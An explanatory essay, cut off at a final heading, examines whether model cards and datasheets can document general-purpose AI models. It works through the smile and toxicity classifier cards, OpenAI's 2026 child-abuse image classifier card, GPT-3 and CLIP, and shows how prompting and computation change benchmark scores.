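# Whether model cards and datasheets can document open-ended general-purpose models

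## What model cards and datasheets are meant to do

A model card is a short document that a developer releases with a trained machine-learning model. It states what the model is for, how well it did in tests and where it is likely to fail. A datasheet is the counterpart for data, in which the people who made a dataset answer set questions about why they made it, what it contains and how others should use it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the datasheet, and *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the model card. Model cards have since become common. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a card of some kind for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download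 and run) on the sharing platform Hugging Face.

Both formats were designed around models with one known task, such as scoring a comment for rudeness, but many models now in wide use have no single task. People ask the same chatbot to draft a letter, debug a program and explain a rash, none of which its developer listed in advance. Whether a card or a datasheet is still useful for such a model matters in practice. A company choosing a model wants to know whether the developer tested it on anything like the company's own task. A regulator has to decide what information to require from developers and how far to trust it. People who never chose the model, such as job applicants it screens, are in the weakest position. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that they too could use a card, if only to "pursue remedies".

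In 2018, buyers of commercial face-recognition systems had little information to judge them by. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that such systems failed to detect her face, and her later work with collaborators showed disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. These errors became known only after companies had deployed the systems. Mitchell and colleagues compared the situation with car safety, where testers started using crash dummies with female proportions only after researchers had found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

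### The nine fields of a model card

Mitchell and colleagues set the length of a card at one to two pages and divided it into nine fields.

| Field | What the developer records | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version and type it is, where to send questions | Spotting conflicts of interest; matching known bugs to the right version |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses that are out of scope | A quick grasp of what the model is and is not for |
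| Factors | Groups of people, instruments (such as camera type) and environments (such as lighting) that may change performance | Showing where results may differ, and which differences the developer tested |
| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds, estimates of uncertainty | Tying the numbers to the real effects of each kind of error |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, how the developer prepared them | Letting others judge the tests and build on them |
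| Training data | The same details where possible; at the least, how the data divide among groups | Indicating biases the model may have absorbed |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor alone and for factors in combination | Exposing errors that an average hides |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, bearing on human life, possible harms, steps taken against them | Recording which risks the developer considered |
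| Caveats and recommendations | Missing groups, further tests needed, the ideal test data | Warning readers about gaps in the other fields |

The most distinctive demand in the quantitative analyses is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting test results separately for each group or condition instead of as one average. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of groups, because a model can perform well for each group overall and still fail people who belong to two of them. They illustrated this with a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma Degraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company could not have done so because it employed many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

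Most other fields in a model card depend on the model's intended use. The developer chooses which groups to test based on what the model is for and where people may deploy it. The choice of metrics also depends on use. For example, someone running a surveillance system may care most about the people it misses, while those under surveillance care about how often it wrongly picks them out. Test data should represent typical use and also include harder cases. For a model intended for one workplace, Mitchell and colleagues suggested one test set that matches the staff and another with people from outside that population, such as children and the elderly. The card for a smile detector, one of their two worked examples, shows that this can work well when the task is narrow. A developer without a definite use in mind needs another basis for choosing groups, metrics and test data. The 2019 paper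 offers little guidance on this, beyond a mention that a developer may have had "general or specific tasks in mind".

Published model cards do not always follow the design. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with ethics guidelines and documentation frameworks. Developers consistently described data, training and performance, but rarely the factors that affect accuracy. The sample is small. Earlier studies had singled out half of the cards for praise, so the typical card is probably even less complete.

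### The datasheet's seven groups of questions

Gebru and colleagues took the idea of datasheets from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended usage. Their version for datasets has about fifty questions in seven groups, which roughly follow the stages of a dataset's life.

The questions on motivation cover who made the dataset, why, and who funded it, so that creators have to spell out their reasons and disclose funding interests. Creators also describe the dataset's composition, including what the items are, how many there are, whether they are a sample of something larger, and whether they include errors, offensive material or personal information. Prospective users need these answers to judge whether the data suit a task. The questions on collection cover how the creators obtained the data, what they paid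 the people who gathered it, and whether the people in it consented. A researcher without access to the dataset could also use these answers to build a similar one.

The next section covers preprocessing, cleaning and labelling. Users need to know what the creators did to the raw data because some processing makes it unsuitable for certain tasks. For example, text reduced to a "bag of words", which counts words but discards their order, cannot be used for tasks that depend on word order. The uses section lists the tasks people have already used the dataset for, others it might suit, and any it should not be used for. The distribution section covers who will receive the data and under what licence or legal restrictions. The maintenance section covers who looks after the dataset, how they will correct errors and announce updates, and what happens to old versions.

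Gebru and colleagues wanted the process of answering a datasheet's questions to matter as much as the finished document. They opposed automating it, and asked creators to read many of the questions before collecting any data, while they could still change their plans. They also tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams were more willing to answer legal and ethical questions at the relevant stage of their work, so Gebru and colleagues removed the separate section for these questions and distributed them among the other sections. The model card kept ethical considerations in a separate field near the end, and Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that this vague placement is one reason published cards have so little ethical detail.

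"Datasheets for Datasets" acknowledges that creators "cannot anticipate every possible use of a dataset" and that its questions are awkward for data that keep changing. If the data change infrequently, it recommends a new datasheet with each new version.

### What makes a model general-purpose

A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, is trained on broad data, and people can use it for many tasks its developer did not specify. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the European Commission, similarly defines it as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. *Recital 99* of the Act gives large generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, as the typical example.

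Some uses of a general-purpose model are unknown at release because the companies that build products with it, and the people who use them, have not thought of those uses yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how such models are developed. Developers first train the model on a very large and varied body of data, which gives it a broad base of information without tying it to one job. They then refine it with further training. Before most people can use the model, someone has to turn it into a product, which the report calls a system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The company that builds the product, called the deployer, is often not the developer. A retailer might commission a customer-service chatbot that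 runs on another firm's model, and the developer may never hear of it.

The model's abilities may also be partly unknown. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, cite OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out intermediate steps could significantly improve its performance. A developer who had documented GPT-3 honestly at the outset would still have understated what it could do.

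### Four questions to put to any such document

*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies, but leaves general-purpose models for future research. Of the frameworks' intended benefits, information about a system's risks and suitable uses matters most to an outside reader. How well a document provides this information can be judged by whether it names the uses, reports tests that cover them, stays accurate as the system changes, and can be checked by an outsider.

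A model card should describe intended uses clearly enough that a reader with a particular job in mind can tell whether the developer meant the model for it. Mitchell and colleagues let developers define a use as broadly or narrowly as they like; a plant-recognition model might be for the whole world or for the Pacific Northwest. The card should also list uses that are out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues modelled this entry on the warning labels on food and toys, which a manufacturer can write only after imagining the misuse.

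Tests can miss a model's errors even when the scores are accurate. In one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmark tests as more reliable versions did.

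The second worked example in the model-card paper shows why it is difficult to keep a card accurate. It covers two versions of a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian"; by version 5 its makers had reduced the disparity. A reader relying on the old results would have misjudged version 5, and Mitchell and colleagues concluded that every release needs an updated card. Developers of general-purpose models may retrain them after release or connect them to new tools, and deciding which of those changes counts as a new release requires judgment.

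Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged from the beginning that a model card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They asked developers to include public test data so that others could run comparisons, and they recommended third-party audits alongside the card. Both kinds of outside check are harder with the largest models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies usually limit what they disclose about training data, and developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes independent replication infeasible. Winecoff and Bogen add that thorough documentation inside a company does not guarantee that anyone outside will see it.

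### Where opinion divides

Mitchell and colleagues, who invented the model card, take the broadest view of what it can document. They wrote that developers can use the framework to document "any trained machine learning model" and can tailor the fields to the model, the context and the readers. On that view, a general-purpose model needs different entries, and perhaps a longer card, but can use the same form.

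Gebru, a co-author of both original proposals, later helped propose a stricter rule for data. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that developers should budget for documentation when they plan a dataset and collect only as much data as they can document thoroughly within that budget. Developers who collect more risk "documentation debt", the paper's term for having datasets that are undocumented and too large to document afterwards.

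Shevlane and colleagues are more concerned with unintended abilities, such as skill in cyberattacks or weapons design, which a statement of intended use would not reveal. They want developers to test what a model can do and whether it tends to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists tests for harmful capabilities among the common tools of risk analysis. Developers now publish such results in system cards, which cover a model together with its safeguards and the product around it.

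Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can settle safety questions by examining a model alone, because the answers depend on where and how people deploy it. Their example is a phishing email, whose text is that of an ordinary email. The malicious content is in the linked page or attachment, which the model cannot access. If they are right, a document about the model alone describes the wrong unit. However, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures do belong at the model level.

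## Cards for two single-purpose image classifiers

A classifier, which sorts each input into one of a few fixed categories, is the easiest kind of model to document on its own. Mitchell and colleagues chose classifiers for both of their worked examples. One classifies photographs of faces as smiling or not smiling. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built it in 2018 by taking a network trained for face recognition and training it further on CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity photographs labeled for smiles, age and gender.

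### The smile detector

The developers meant the detector for fun applications such as drawing cartoon smiles onto photographs, for describing pictures to blind people, and for finding smiling photos. They particularly intended it for younger audiences. They ruled out emotion detection in one line of the card, because the annotators had judged only how faces looked, not what people felt. A firm hoping to score job applicants' enthusiasm on video could learn from that line that the model is unsuitable.

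The card also lists age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as factors that might affect the detector's accuracy. The developers tested only age and gender, since no public smile-detection dataset had labels for the rest. A reader can therefore see which tests are missing, and the card's closing caveats repeat that the results do not cover race or skin type.

The detector gives each photograph a score, and the developers set the decision threshold at 0.5, so a face counts as smiling if its score is above that. With a higher threshold, the detector would label fewer unsmiling faces as smiling but miss more real smiles. Mitchell and colleagues wanted digital cards to include a slider so that readers could see the errors at other thresholds.

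The card reports four error rates, which are easy to confuse. Suppose the detector runs on 1,000 faces, 500 of them smiling. It labels 480 faces as smiling, 30 of them incorrectly, and the other 520 as not smiling, 50 of them incorrectly.

| Error rate | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of unsmiling faces that the detector labels as smiling | 30 of 500, or 6% |
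| False negative rate | Share of smiling faces that it misses | 50 of 500, or 10% |
| False discovery rate | Share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong | 30 of 480, or 6.3% |
| False omission rate | Share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong | 50 of 520, or 9.6% |

The real detector's error rates were all between 4% and 14%. When broken down by age and gender, the false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for any other group, so a "smiling" label on an older man's photograph is more likely to be wrong. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the detector missed a larger share of their smiles.

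The false discovery rate may be high for older men because the detector raises more false alarms for them or because they smile less often in the test photographs. In the invented example, if only 300 of the 1,000 faces were smiling and the detector were just as accurate, it would label 270 smiles correctly and 42 unsmiling faces wrongly. The false discovery rate would more than double, to 13.5%, while the false positive rate would stay the same. This is a good reason to print all four rates. Mitchell and colleagues suggest further training on images of older men, which would help more with false alarms than with a shortage of smiles.

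They also conclude from the results that the detector may be a poor choice for a diverse audience, and that it suits jobs where finding a smile matters more than confirming that there is none, such as an app that picks out "fun moments" from an album. A wrong pick there wastes a second or two of the user's time.

### The toxicity scorer

The other worked example is the comment classifier whose results changed so much between versions 1 and 5. Jigsaw developed it in 2017 to predict how likely people are to find a comment toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive them out of a discussion. It was meant to help human moderators, give feedback to people writing comments and let readers filter what they see. The card rules out fully automated moderation and judgments about particular individuals.

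Real comments are a poor test of whether such a model treats groups alike, because so many comments about certain groups are abusive. A model that had merely learned to associate "gay" with abuse would do well on them. The testers therefore wrote toxic and harmless template sentences and swapped identity terms into each. For each term, they measured how well the model separated toxic from harmless sentences, without fixing a threshold for toxicity.

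Some users had already noticed version 1's trouble with such terms, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a routine card might have helped the developers find it earlier. The card shows the two versions' results on the same test side by side, so a reader can see what the repair achieved. Updating the card took little work because the model's job had not changed between versions and the developers could run the old test again.

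### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images

Platforms find known child sexual abuse images by hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of images that people have already verified. New images have no such fingerprint, so platforms also use classifiers to estimate whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for one such classifier. ROOST, which makes free software for online safety teams, describes it in the announcement *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) as the first model card for any classifier of this kind.

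The delay until 2026 had little to do with the format. In *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) attribute it partly to a lack of competition. Fewer than five classifiers for new abuse material were on sale, and their developers had little to gain from publishing. None wanted to be the first to release imperfect figures, with no rival's figures for comparison. Customers often could not tell whether a product was trained on confirmed abuse images or combined a nudity detector with an age estimator, although the two methods fail on different images. Some organisations gave up on the tools because they could not evaluate them.

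OpenAI developed its classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American non-profit that collects reports of child sexual abuse material. The partnership let OpenAI train and test the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. The classifier has a main signal for abuse material and a separate signal for whether the material may be AI-generated, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Vetted organisations can use the classifier for free.

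The most important result in the card is that the classifier detected abuse images tagged as Black less often than those of other racial groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported groups. At those rates, the classifier would miss about 387 of every 1,000 abuse images tagged as Black and between 97 and 155 of every 1,000 for the other groups.

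An overall average could easily have hidden this. If one test image in ten were tagged as Black and the classifier detected 88% of the rest, its overall detection rate would be about 85%, no worse than the lowest figure among the other groups. A customer who saw only that average would have no reason to look further.

A deployer that knows about the gap can lower the threshold so that the classifier flags more images and misses fewer. It would have to do this for everyone, since uploads are not labeled by race, and a larger share of the flagged images would then be harmless. The card gives detailed figures on this trade-off. A deployer could also keep a high threshold for urgent action and send images with middling scores to human reviewers. Review helps only with images that reach a reviewer, so adding staff without changing the threshold would not help with the 387. François and colleagues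 also suggest separate safeguards for the kinds of image a classifier handles badly, or changes to the platform that reduce its reliance on automatic detection.

According to ROOST, OpenAI also disclosed that the classifier does less well on images of the youngest children. OpenAI has not tested it on video, so a platform that hosts mostly video would learn from the card that there is no evidence of how well the classifier works on such content.

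The number of reviewers a deployer needs depends on precision, the share of flagged images that show abuse. OpenAI's card includes a section on why precision in a prepared test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. The reason is the same arithmetic that affects the results for older men's smiles. An invented classifier might flag 90% of abuse images and 1% of harmless ones. In a test set with 1,000 of each, it raises 910 flags and 900 are correct, a precision of about 99%. On a platform where 100 of every million uploads show abuse, the same classifier finds 90 of them and also flags about 10,000 harmless images, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

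OpenAI therefore evaluated the classifier on user uploads as well. It estimated that the new tool would flag 48% fewer images than its existing one while finding about as many abusive ones, as Newsroom America reports. That would make each flag nearly twice as likely to be right. Among the outside companies that tried it, reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, and at invideo AI one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures measure different things on different platforms, and a new customer should not expect to match either.

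### Why the format suits these models

Each of these classifiers has a fixed set of outputs. The smile detector can make only two kinds of mistake, reporting a smile that isn't there or missing a real one, and all four error rates come from counting those mistakes. Counting them requires a correct answer for every test image. CelebA's annotators supplied the answers for smiles, and NCMEC's past cases made them possible for abuse images. The correct answer is less certain for toxicity, because the labels record what a crowd of paid or volunteer raters found rude, but a tester can still count how often the classifier's output differs from those labels.

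The conditions can also be counted. Two genders and two age groups make four combinations. Reporting four error rates for each gives sixteen numbers, which fit on a single page with error bars.

Above all, each model does one task, so outsiders can work out in advance what its developer should test. In April 2026 François and colleagues listed what a card for an abuse-image classifier should include, such as results for photographic and AI-generated material and error rates by skin tone, gender and age. OpenAI's card, published seven months later, included results for both kinds of material and by age, race and sex, so these critics had outlined most of the test plan without needing to see the classifier.

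### What a reader still has to take on trust

Even for these models, readers cannot inspect the training data. The toxicity classifier's data are proprietary, and the card describes them only broadly, as comments from forums such as those of Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, with crowdsourced labels. The training images for OpenAI's classifier must stay restricted because possessing such images is a crime in most places, so outsiders trying to explain the 61.3% cannot check whether the training set contained too few images of Black children.

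Test sets may also differ from real use. The smile detector's developers chose CelebA as a "basic proof-of-concept", and the detector probably performs better on celebrities' photographs than it would on a blind person's family album, which it is meant to describe. The template sentences for the toxicity scorer cover only a small set of very specific comments. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly qualify their main finding, that abuse of Black children may be more likely to go undetected "if the test set is true to life". They add that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance, which is what an image classifier responds to.

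Customers also cannot yet use the figures to choose between products because, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, no other developer has published a card. They think other classifiers are likely to have similar biases, given what researchers have found in other moderation tools. A customer who switched to an undocumented product because of the 61.3% would not know whether its gap was smaller or larger.

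Finally, the numbers in the card come from the developer. Mitchell and colleagues doubted in 2019 that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, "whether intended or unintended". The praise for OpenAI's card also comes partly from interested parties. Mitchell, who co-wrote the assessment, helped to invent the format. Another co-author, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST, which built the classifier into its own moderation software at launch. Still, the 61.3% figure is easier to believe than the favourable results around it, because a company has no obvious motive to invent such an embarrassing number.

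An outsider with access to the smile classifier could rerun its test on CelebA. The law prevents outsiders from doing the same with abuse images, so François and colleagues propose closed evaluation servers. Developers would submit their models to a trusted body such as NCMEC, which would hold a set of verified test images. It would return results broken down by type of content and by group, in a standard form ready for a model card. The developers would never handle the test images, and customers could compare classifiers on the same test. According to ROOST, OpenAI's card includes a call for shared, independent benchmarking.

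## The first cards for general-purpose models: GPT-3 and CLIP

François and colleagues could list what a card for an abuse-image classifier should contain before seeing one, because they knew what the classifier was for. OpenAI did not have that knowledge about GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020. GPT-3 continues whatever text a user gives it. If the text is three customer complaints, each followed by a one-line summary, and then a fourth complaint, the likely continuation is a summary of the fourth. Given other text, the same model can translate or act as a chatbot. OpenAI invited customers to try it on "virtually any English language task".

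### GPT-3: a card and a review process

By September 2020 OpenAI had published a model card for GPT-3, in which it discussed the biases that would show up in generated text. People could use GPT-3 only through an API, which let their software send text to the model on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI decided which uses to allow for each customer. Before an application went live, OpenAI asked how open-ended and how risky it was, who would use it, and what the applicant would do about misuse. The company preferred API access to releasing the weights partly because it is "hard to predict the downstream use cases of our models".

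InstructGPT, dated January 2022, is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. The intended-use field of its card contains little detail. OpenAI listed the intended direct users as developers who access the model through the API. This identifies customers by how they connect, so a hospital and a games studio both qualify. Developers outside OpenAI also had difficulty specifying intended uses. *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces a card for a multilingual language model built for public research. The card lists "text generation" as a direct use and states that the listed uses "are not exhaustive".

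A tester also cannot derive the card's factors and metrics from an entry like "text generation", because factual errors matter in a product description but not in a limerick. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which reports on a workshop about GPT-3, records one participant's view that the model's wide range of abilities makes it hard to scope all its uses. The report adds that it is "a priori impossible to anticipate all potential behaviors" because GPT-3 accepts any input.

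In November 2021 OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021). Tens of thousands of developers were already using OpenAI's models, and OpenAI observed that many had no background in AI or software engineering. It expected newcomers to "find creative ways" to apply the models. By reviewing applications, the company learned what its customers were building, which no model card written in advance could have told it. Readers outside the company learned less, mainly that OpenAI would decide which applications to approve.

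### CLIP: every deployed use out of scope

OpenAI's CLIP, from January 2021, connects images with text. One part of the model turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a caption. Training pushes the two lists closer when the image and caption belong together. To classify a photograph, a user types candidate labels, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and CLIP scores how well each fits. Each user therefore chooses the categories, whereas the smile detector's developer had fixed its two possible outputs.

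OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP lists AI researchers as the primary intended users and the study of robustness and generalisation as the purpose. It puts every deployed use, "whether commercial or not", out of scope. OpenAI also advises against undeployed uses, such as image search in a constrained setting, unless someone has tested the model thoroughly with a fixed set of labels. It rules out surveillance and facial recognition however well the model performs, and limits use to English.

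CLIP's performance varies with the labels it is given. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), an audit by OpenAI staff and a former colleague, found that letting users write their own categories can change how biases appear. According to Biometric Update's *Bias found in new OpenAI computer vision model*, the auditors ran CLIP on 10,000 photographs of faces with labels that included "gorilla", "thief" and "suspicious person". CLIP put 4.9% of the images in a non-human category, and 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women in categories related to crime. These rates depend on the labels as well as the model, because without "thief", CLIP would have had to put the faces it gave that label in another category.

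CLIP's labels also depended on the decision threshold. At a high threshold, it attached labels such as "lawmaker" to photographs of both male and female members of the US Congress. At lower thresholds, "prisoner" and "mobster" started to appear for men, and "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women.

The factors OpenAI tested were race, gender and age. CLIP identified gender with more than 96% accuracy in every racial group, and averaged about 93% on race and 63% on age. These are the card's only accuracy figures broken down by group, but OpenAI said it ran the tests to look for risks and did not endorse such tasks.

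The performance entry lists 33 test datasets, ranging from food, flowers and aircraft to handwritten digits and hateful memes, and refers readers to the research paper for the scores. In many of these tests, OpenAI used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers while the model stays unchanged. OpenAI warned that this method can underestimate what CLIP can do.

### What people used CLIP for

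Later in 2021 LAION, a grassroots group that builds open datasets, used CLIP to assemble LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images from the web. As *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) describes, LAION used CLIP to score how well each image matched its caption and discarded every pair with a similarity below 0.3. About 414 million pairs remained.

LAION also used CLIP to flag pornographic and similar images. Birhane and colleagues searched the captions for the word "Desi", which refers to people from South Asia, and found 34,516 matches. In 11,782 of these, the caption or web address also contained a term such as "porn", "xxxx" or "hot". The CLIP-based flag marked 164 of the 11,782 as unsuitable and 2,291 as unsure. A word search will also catch innocent pictures, so not every unmarked image was a miss. Still, none of the 33 datasets in CLIP's card tested the model's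 ability to detect such images.

Companies then trained image generators on data that CLIP had filtered. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) names Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and notes that both OpenAI and LAION had stated that their releases were not ready for commercial purposes. The resulting models reached tens of millions of people, who did not need to know that CLIP existed. LAION could also have argued that filtering a research dataset was not a deployed use, since other people did the deployment later.

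Some companies offered CLIP directly. Roboflow's *CLIP* page describes a cloud service that customers can call to compare images with text. OpenAI released the model under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, and Roboflow tells customers that they need no commercial licence. NVIDIA listed CLIP in its model catalogue, with a notice that anyone testing it assumes the risk of harm.

In a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, *Question regarding CLIP's model open-sourceness and commerciality*, developers reconciled the licence with the card. One participant read the card as meaning only that OpenAI had not assessed commercial applications. Another asked whether a CLIP-based model was therefore safe to use in a commercial app, and was told that it was, because of its licence. Hugging Face has counted 6.4 million downloads of one version of CLIP in a single month. Many are probably automatic,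 but research seems unlikely to account for the rest.

### What a blanket exclusion achieves

Mitchell and colleagues intended the out-of-scope entry for uses that a reasonable person might try by mistake. One of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). Another is a note that a model works only on black-and-white images, with a recommendation of a different model for colour. Such entries help a reader tell good uses from bad ones. CLIP's general exclusion does not, because it rules out both a shop sorting catalogue photographs and a clinic sorting X-rays, although a mistake does far more harm in the clinic.

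The exclusion had some value. It was honest, because OpenAI had not tested CLIP for any particular deployment. Beside it, OpenAI also explained that a deployer should fix a list of labels and test the model on them. Some researchers passed the warning on. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022), which uses CLIP's scores to train a captioning model, cites the card and puts deployed uses of the new model out of scope as well.

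Nothing enforced the CLIP card's advice against all deployment. OpenAI could turn away a GPT-3 customer, but anyone could download CLIP under a licence that allowed what the card advised against, and companies followed the licence. Ruling out every deployment was also easy for OpenAI, because it avoided approving a use that later proved harmful and did not have to judge which deployments were more dangerous. The card's narrower entries, on surveillance and on languages other than English, gave readers more practical guidance.

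### Why testing every use is not feasible

OpenAI might have replaced the blanket exclusion with test results for a long list of uses. The number of test items required would depend partly on how precise each score had to be. If a model gets about half of its n test items right, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n), or 4.9 percentage points for 400 items. Testing a smile detector to that precision on each of four groups of people would take 1,600 photographs, which is a modest amount of work.

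Suppose the developer of a general-purpose model lists 50 tasks and wants results for each in 20 languages, for six groups of people and with five prompting methods. That makes 50 × 20 × 6 × 5 = 30,000 combinations. At 400 items each, the developer needs 12 million test results. Reusing the same questions for all five prompting methods reduces the number of different items to 2.4 million, but someone still has to grade 12 million answers. At a minute each, that is 200,000 hours, or about a hundred years of full-time work. Software can grade arithmetic and much computer code, but it is less reliable at grading a letter of condolence. Even with perfect grading, about 1,500 of the 30,000 results would miss the true value by more than their stated margin by chance.

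The developer could avoid most of this work by testing each language, task, group and prompting method separately. There are 81 of these, so 32,400 items would be enough. But this assumes that a model that is good at medical questions and good at Swahili is also good at medical questions in Swahili. Mitchell and colleagues asked for results on combinations of groups because such assumptions fail.

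Whichever method the developer chooses, the list contains only tasks that someone thought of. OpenAI tested CLIP on 33 varied datasets, but none of them covered selecting training pictures for an image generator.

Testing a language model on a broad suite of benchmarks is one alternative to testing every use, but it samples those uses less reliably than a poll samples voters. Two such suites are HELM, from researchers at Stanford, and BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 benchmarks. Pollsters can learn about millions of voters from a thousand because they know who the voters are and can pick among them at random. Nobody has a list of all the uses of a language model or knows how common each one is. People contribute benchmarks because the tasks interest them and have answers they can grade.

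The average score therefore describes performance on the suite, which may not match anyone's actual use. A model that scored 90% on 195 benchmarks and 30% on the other five would average 88.5%, which would mislead a company whose work resembles those five. The company would learn more from the benchmark closest to its own task than from the average. Suites are useful for finding such a benchmark and for comparing models.

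A developer that runs a model on its own computers can get closer to a real sample by drawing test items from users' requests. But those requests exist only after people start using the model, and a card normally comes out at release. For a model that people download, like CLIP, the developer never sees the requests. The mix of uses also changes as people discover what a model can do.

### One model, many scores

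Even when the task is known and the test is good, a model's score depends on elicitation, which means the prompting, tools or further training that a tester uses to bring out what the model can do. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) was an early demonstration of this. It used text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model that OpenAI had trained further with data up to June 2021, so this is not the model that the 2020 card described.

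The researchers tested the model on MultiArith, a set of school arithmetic problems with several steps. In a typical problem, the model has to work out the cost of a restaurant meal for 15 people when adults pay $5 each and the eight children eat free. When the researchers asked only for the answer, the model got 17.7% right. They then added the sentence "Let's think step by step," and the model wrote out its working. They fed this back to the model with a second prompt for the final number, and accuracy rose to 78.7%. On GSM8K, a harder set of word problems, it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

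Results varied with the wording of the prompt. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automated search for prompts, which found a longer sentence that worked slightly better still.

| What the testers added to the question | Accuracy of text-davinci-002 on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| "By using the fact that the earth is round," | 9.3% |
| Nothing except a request for the answer | 17.7% |
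| Eight solved problems without working | 33.8% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| The sentence from the automated search | 82.0% |
| Eight solved problems with working | 93.0% |

The model was the same in every row, so any one of these numbers would be nearly meaningless on a card that left out the prompt.

The original GPT-3 of 2020 scored lower but improved in the same way. Its largest version, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), went from 3.3% to 19.0% with the added sentence and to 44.3% with worked examples.

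Step-by-step prompting did not always help. With it, text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.6% on one set of simpler addition and subtraction problems, and from 68.8% to 64.6% on a test of common sense. The prompting made almost no difference for the smaller versions of GPT-3.

Some low scores also reflect how the model was tested more than what it can do. Kojima and colleagues asked whether a coin would still be heads up after a series of flips, a question that guessing would get right half the time. The model scored 12.8% when the prompt ended with one phrase, probably because it didn't answer in the expected form, and 53.8% when it ended with another. Changing the closing phrase on MultiArith raised the starting score only from 17.7% to 22.7%, so most of the improvement there was real.

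Testers can also raise a score by using more computation. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM solved 12.5% of the GSM8K problems when asked directly and 43.0% with the step-by-step sentence. When the researchers had it work through each problem 40 times and took the most common answer, it solved 70.1%. Further training can also raise the score. A version of GPT-3 trained on the task solved 33%, and 55% with the addition of a verifier, a model that judges whether proposed solutions are correct.

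Developers have since built these methods into the models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes reasoning models, which learn to work through problems in several steps by reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. They also search among possible solutions while answering. Users of these models no longer have to know the right prompt, but the score now depends on how much computation the tester allows. The survey also reports that compressing a model to make it cheaper to run can make its performance collapse past a certain point.

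Other people can keep training a model long after its release. Five years after CLIP came out, *Tune-Up Open-Weight CLIP* (2026) presented a new method of training it further. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) accompanied a retrained version, CS-CLIP, which has its own model card. OpenAI's 2021 results do not apply to these later versions.

A developer can solve part of this problem by publishing the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget beside each score. Readers should then treat the score as what the tester got out of the model, and expect that others may get more. This matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a low score can be a reason to release the model.

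### The dispute over emergent capabilities

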